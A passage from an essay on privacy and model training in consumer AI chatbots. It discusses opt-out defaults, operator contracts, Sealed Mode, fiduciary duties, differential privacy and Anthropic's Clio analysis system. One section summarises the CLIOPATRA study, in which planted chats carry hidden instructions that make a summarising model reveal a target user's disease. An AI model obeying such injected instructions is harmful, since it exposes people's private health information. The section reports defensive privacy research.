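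If providers had to ask first, they would lose conversations from people who now leave the default alone. The size of the loss is unknown because providers have not published how many people would agree if asked. Volunteers may also differ from other users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that WildChat, a dataset of chats collected with users' consent, contains more casual and creative use than Claude's own traffic. A provider could reduce such differences by inviting or paying people whose languages or questions are missing.

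The question helps only if training is off by default. In an appendix to that report, Anthropic describes some users as having "opted in" to training, but existing users who accepted its 2025 terms saw a switch that was already on. Even a well-informed user cannot withdraw consent from a finished model, and she cannot consent on her father's behalf.

### Letting the operator negotiate

Business contracts usually exclude training on employees' conversations, so companies rarely rely on each employee to turn it off. Airtel could ask for the same term on behalf of its 360 million customers. It has lawyers who can read a provider's policies, and it can offer access to those customers, which Perplexity wanted. Customers who want to contribute their conversations could still turn training on.

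This would spare people from having to notice the default, including those who never saw the offer page, such as a child using a parent's phone. The provider might ask for more money or offer a shorter free period in return. Perplexity might have accepted the term without asking for either, since the deal brought it tens of millions of downloads.

No operator appears to have announced such a term, perhaps partly because few customers ask about training. An operator might even bargain to get data for itself. The contract would also have to cover the conversations that remain when the free year ends.

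### Separate switches and sealed conversations

The first of Christakis's ten recommendations to providers is to separate the controls for chat history, storage periods and training. A Gemini customer could then keep her old chats while refusing training, and a Claude customer could allow training without accepting longer storage. The change should be easy to make, since ChatGPT users can already refuse training and keep their history.

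Other recommendations would stop a thumbs-up from overriding an opt-out, create separate controls for training, product analysis and safety checks, and tell people, where feasible, when someone reviews their conversations. These changes would make each choice more specific and honest. None would turn training off by default in ordinary chats, so most still depend on customers looking for the controls.

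His most ambitious proposal, Sealed Mode, depends on this much less. It is a clearly labelled part of the assistant for subjects such as health, and Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, lists six protections that would apply there by default:

- no training, apart from narrow safety exceptions that the provider defines in advance;
- a separate memory that the user can see and delete, and that never affects her other chats;
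- no advertisements, and no use of the conversations to choose advertisements elsewhere;
- short storage periods;
- no routine reading by staff, with recorded criteria for any exception;
- strict access controls, permanent access records and periodic independent review.

A temporary chat stays out of the user's history, but the assistant can't use it in later conversations either. In Sealed Mode, the woman who asked Gemini about bleeding in early pregnancy could return a week later without explaining last year's miscarriage again.

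Christakis argues that the technology exists. Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes requests on servers designed so that Apple cannot read or keep them, and Meta has described a similar system for WhatsApp. Providers could declare that they meet the standard, or outside certifiers or regulators could check. Christakis leaves that choice open but considers some independent verification essential.

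In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey that he cites, 45 per cent of American adults thought chatbot companies should never store health information. Sealed Mode would not fully satisfy them, because it keeps a health profile for users who want one.

One difficulty is that conversations mix subjects. The tailor may ask about her father's illness and a customer's unpaid bill in the same message. Either she has to recognise that the subject is sensitive and change modes, or software has to decide for her. Sealing health conversations also removes the material that would do most to improve health answers. A provider could recover some of it by asking people in the sealed part whether they want to donate a particular conversation.

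### Duties that a click cannot waive

A doctor cannot use a patient's secrets for profit just because the patient signed a form. Doctors are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to act for their patients' benefit. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should have comparable duties, because people depend on them, reveal a great deal to them and cannot check what they do. He proposed duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, lighter than a doctor's. A company could still earn money from data, but could not use it to betray the people who trusted it.

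Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the last of these in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies to design products or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. The privacy researcher Jennifer King told a congressional subcommittee in November 2025 that general-purpose chatbots currently "have no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to put users' well-being first, as Christakis notes.

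A duty of loyalty would fix the main weakness of consent, which is that it stops protecting a person once she taps a button she does not understand. The duty would probably allow some training, since a model that explains blood sugar readings better does not harm the tailor. It would be more likely to forbid using her worry about her brother's loan to sell her credit, or training an assistant to keep her talking at the expense of good advice. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return in the second week, so a company has a commercial reason to prefer the bubbly version.

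Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. They argued that a company cannot serve both shareholders and users if its profits depend on users revealing more, and that calling it a fiduciary might discourage stronger rules. Balkin answered that directors must obey the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. A harder problem for training is that users' interests differ. Training on one woman's conversation about bleeding helps the next woman who asks, but the first woman bears the small risk, so loyalty to one conflicts with loyalty to the other.

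India's data protection Act calls any company that decides how to use personal data a "data fiduciary". Despite the name, the Act mainly requires them to give notice, secure data and delete it when its purpose ends. The closest it comes to a duty of loyalty is a ban on processing children's data in ways likely to harm their well-being.

### Acting together

One customer who refuses training has no bargaining power because her refusal changes almost nothing about the resulting model, but a million customers acting together would have some. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suggested that people who supply data could form unions to negotiate payment and conditions. A union could also weigh effects that customers don't take into account when deciding alone, such as what a model learns to infer about people who opted out. But its members would have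 to agree on terms, and a majority with little to hide might sell access on terms that expose a minority.

The Economic Survey proposes that the state do some of the bargaining. Companies that earn substantial revenue from Indian data would contribute something in return. They could choose to train models for local needs, help fund Indian research, support laboratories and courses, or give data and computing power to certified public trusts. Companies that train general-purpose models on Indian personal data would also have to keep that data traceable, and regulators could order them to delete data or retrain a model.

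These are proposals, and they address fairness more than privacy. The tailor would benefit only as a member of the public. Companies would also have to keep a mirrored copy of the data in India, adding another place her conversations could leak from. Keeping her data traceable also conflicts with de-identifying it.

India's registered consent managers will let people withdraw permissions in one place, but they help individuals, not groups. The 2025 rules require them to avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that use people's data, and to run their platforms so that they cannot read the data that passes through them.

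Withdrawing permission for training through a consent manager would be much easier than searching through a provider's settings. But a consent manager can only show permissions from companies that have joined its platform. It has no mandate to negotiate better terms, and it cannot remove a conversation from a trained model. Someone who manages forty permissions on one page may approve them as carelessly as she did one at a time.

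### Mathematical limits on what data can reveal

Differential privacy limits how much the result of an analysis can depend on any one person. Take two sets of data, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular person's records. Let M be an analysis with some randomness in it, and S any group of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

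```
Pr[M(D) ∈ S]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ
```

Pr means "the probability that", e is about 2.718, and smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. The last term, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Suppose a provider wants to know how many of 1,000 customers have asked about a pregnancy. Each customer's phone reports the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. The phone of a customer who asked is therefore three times as likely to send a "yes" as the phone of one who did not, so e^ε is 3, ε is about 1.1 and δ is zero.

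If 100 of 1,000 customers really asked, about 75 of them will report "yes", as will about 225 of the other 900, so the provider receives about 300. It would expect 250 if nobody had asked, and each customer who did ask adds half a "yes" on average, so it doubles the extra 50 to estimate that 100 asked. It still learns little about any one customer. If it previously thought a woman had a 10 per cent chance of having asked, her "yes" should raise that only to 25 per cent.

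Developers can train a model in a similar way by limiting how much each example can change the weights and then adding noise. Google did this for VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it released in 2025 with an ε of 2. It performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, though methods may have improved since. The guarantee applied to each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so someone who contributed hundreds of conversations would get weaker protection than a single passage does.

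Differential privacy reduces the risk that a model will repeat a customer's words to a stranger. It does not stop a model from learning that questions about nausea and soft cheese often come from pregnant women, because that pattern does not depend on any one woman's logs. The provider also still has the original logs.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Providers can learn something from logs without training on them or having staff read them. *Clio* (2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built for this and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. One model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, and a second model summarises each remaining group. Another model then checks the summaries for private information. An analyst might see that many people wanted help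 with a dark comedy, but not what any of them wrote.

In spring 2026 Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, run their own questions through the system. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people handed Claude consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations it studied. Anthropic acknowledges that badly worded questions produce misleading categories and that nobody can check the categories against the chats.

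A provider could use such a system to find out that replies about blood sugar in Marathi often confuse people, and then pay writers to produce better examples. That would give the tailor some of the benefit of training without using her words.

Two tests in 2026 reached different conclusions about how well the system protects people. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the summaries from the three studies. According to Anthropic, the specialists could not identify any user, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. The company plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

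Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, instead attacked a copy of the system that they ran themselves, using invented medical chats:

1. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease.
2. The attacker submits 49 chats that mention those details and contain hidden instructions telling the summarising model to name the disease.
3. The software publishes only groups of at least 50 chats, so a summary appears only if the target's chat joins the 49.
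4. The attacker reads the disease in the summary.

With Claude models running the system and 1,000 other chats in the pool, the attacker named the disease for 17 of 100 targets and was right every time. An attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded for 26 targets, but that number fell to two with 100,000 chats in the pool. The researchers left the final privacy check out of these experiments. They tested it separately and found that it missed serious leaks.

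Anthropic considers an attack using planted chats possible but extremely difficult in practice. An outsider would not know when a study was sampling chats or what question it was meant to answer, the planted chats would have to be randomly selected, and staff review the summaries. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design and plant chats themselves. Anthropic's analysis covers outsiders who plant chats and researchers who design malicious studies, but not one person who does both. The risk is very small for most users, but their protection depends on the attack being impractical.

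*Urania* (2025) describes a similar system with a differential privacy guarantee, which holds even if an attacker plants chats or the models make mistakes. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* also relies partly on differential privacy to protect its published figures. Differential privacy adds noise, which reduces detail and hides rare topics first.

### Which measures change more than the click

Under contextual integrity, a better question on the claim screen, a consent manager or separate switches would change only the condition on which the information passes. These measures would make a customer's agreement more genuine and her refusal easier, which matters because some people would gladly agree. But contractors would still read the chats of those who agree, and the company would still decide what the new model is for.

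A no-training term in the operator's contract stops training on subscribers' chats, even if they never thought about the issue. Whether it also stops staff from reading the chats depends on what else the operator negotiates. Sealed Mode limits both who receives a conversation and how it is used. It comes closest to what a clinic's patients expect, but it covers only what people write in that mode. A duty of loyalty would also apply to what they write outside it, but a court would have to decide what the duty forbids.

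The technical measures protect people mentioned in the logs, for whom the user can't consent. If a provider applies differential privacy to everything the tailor writes, the limit on what the model can reveal applies to her father's blood sugar readings as well as her own words. Differential privacy would still leave open whether the company should use this information to build a product for other people.
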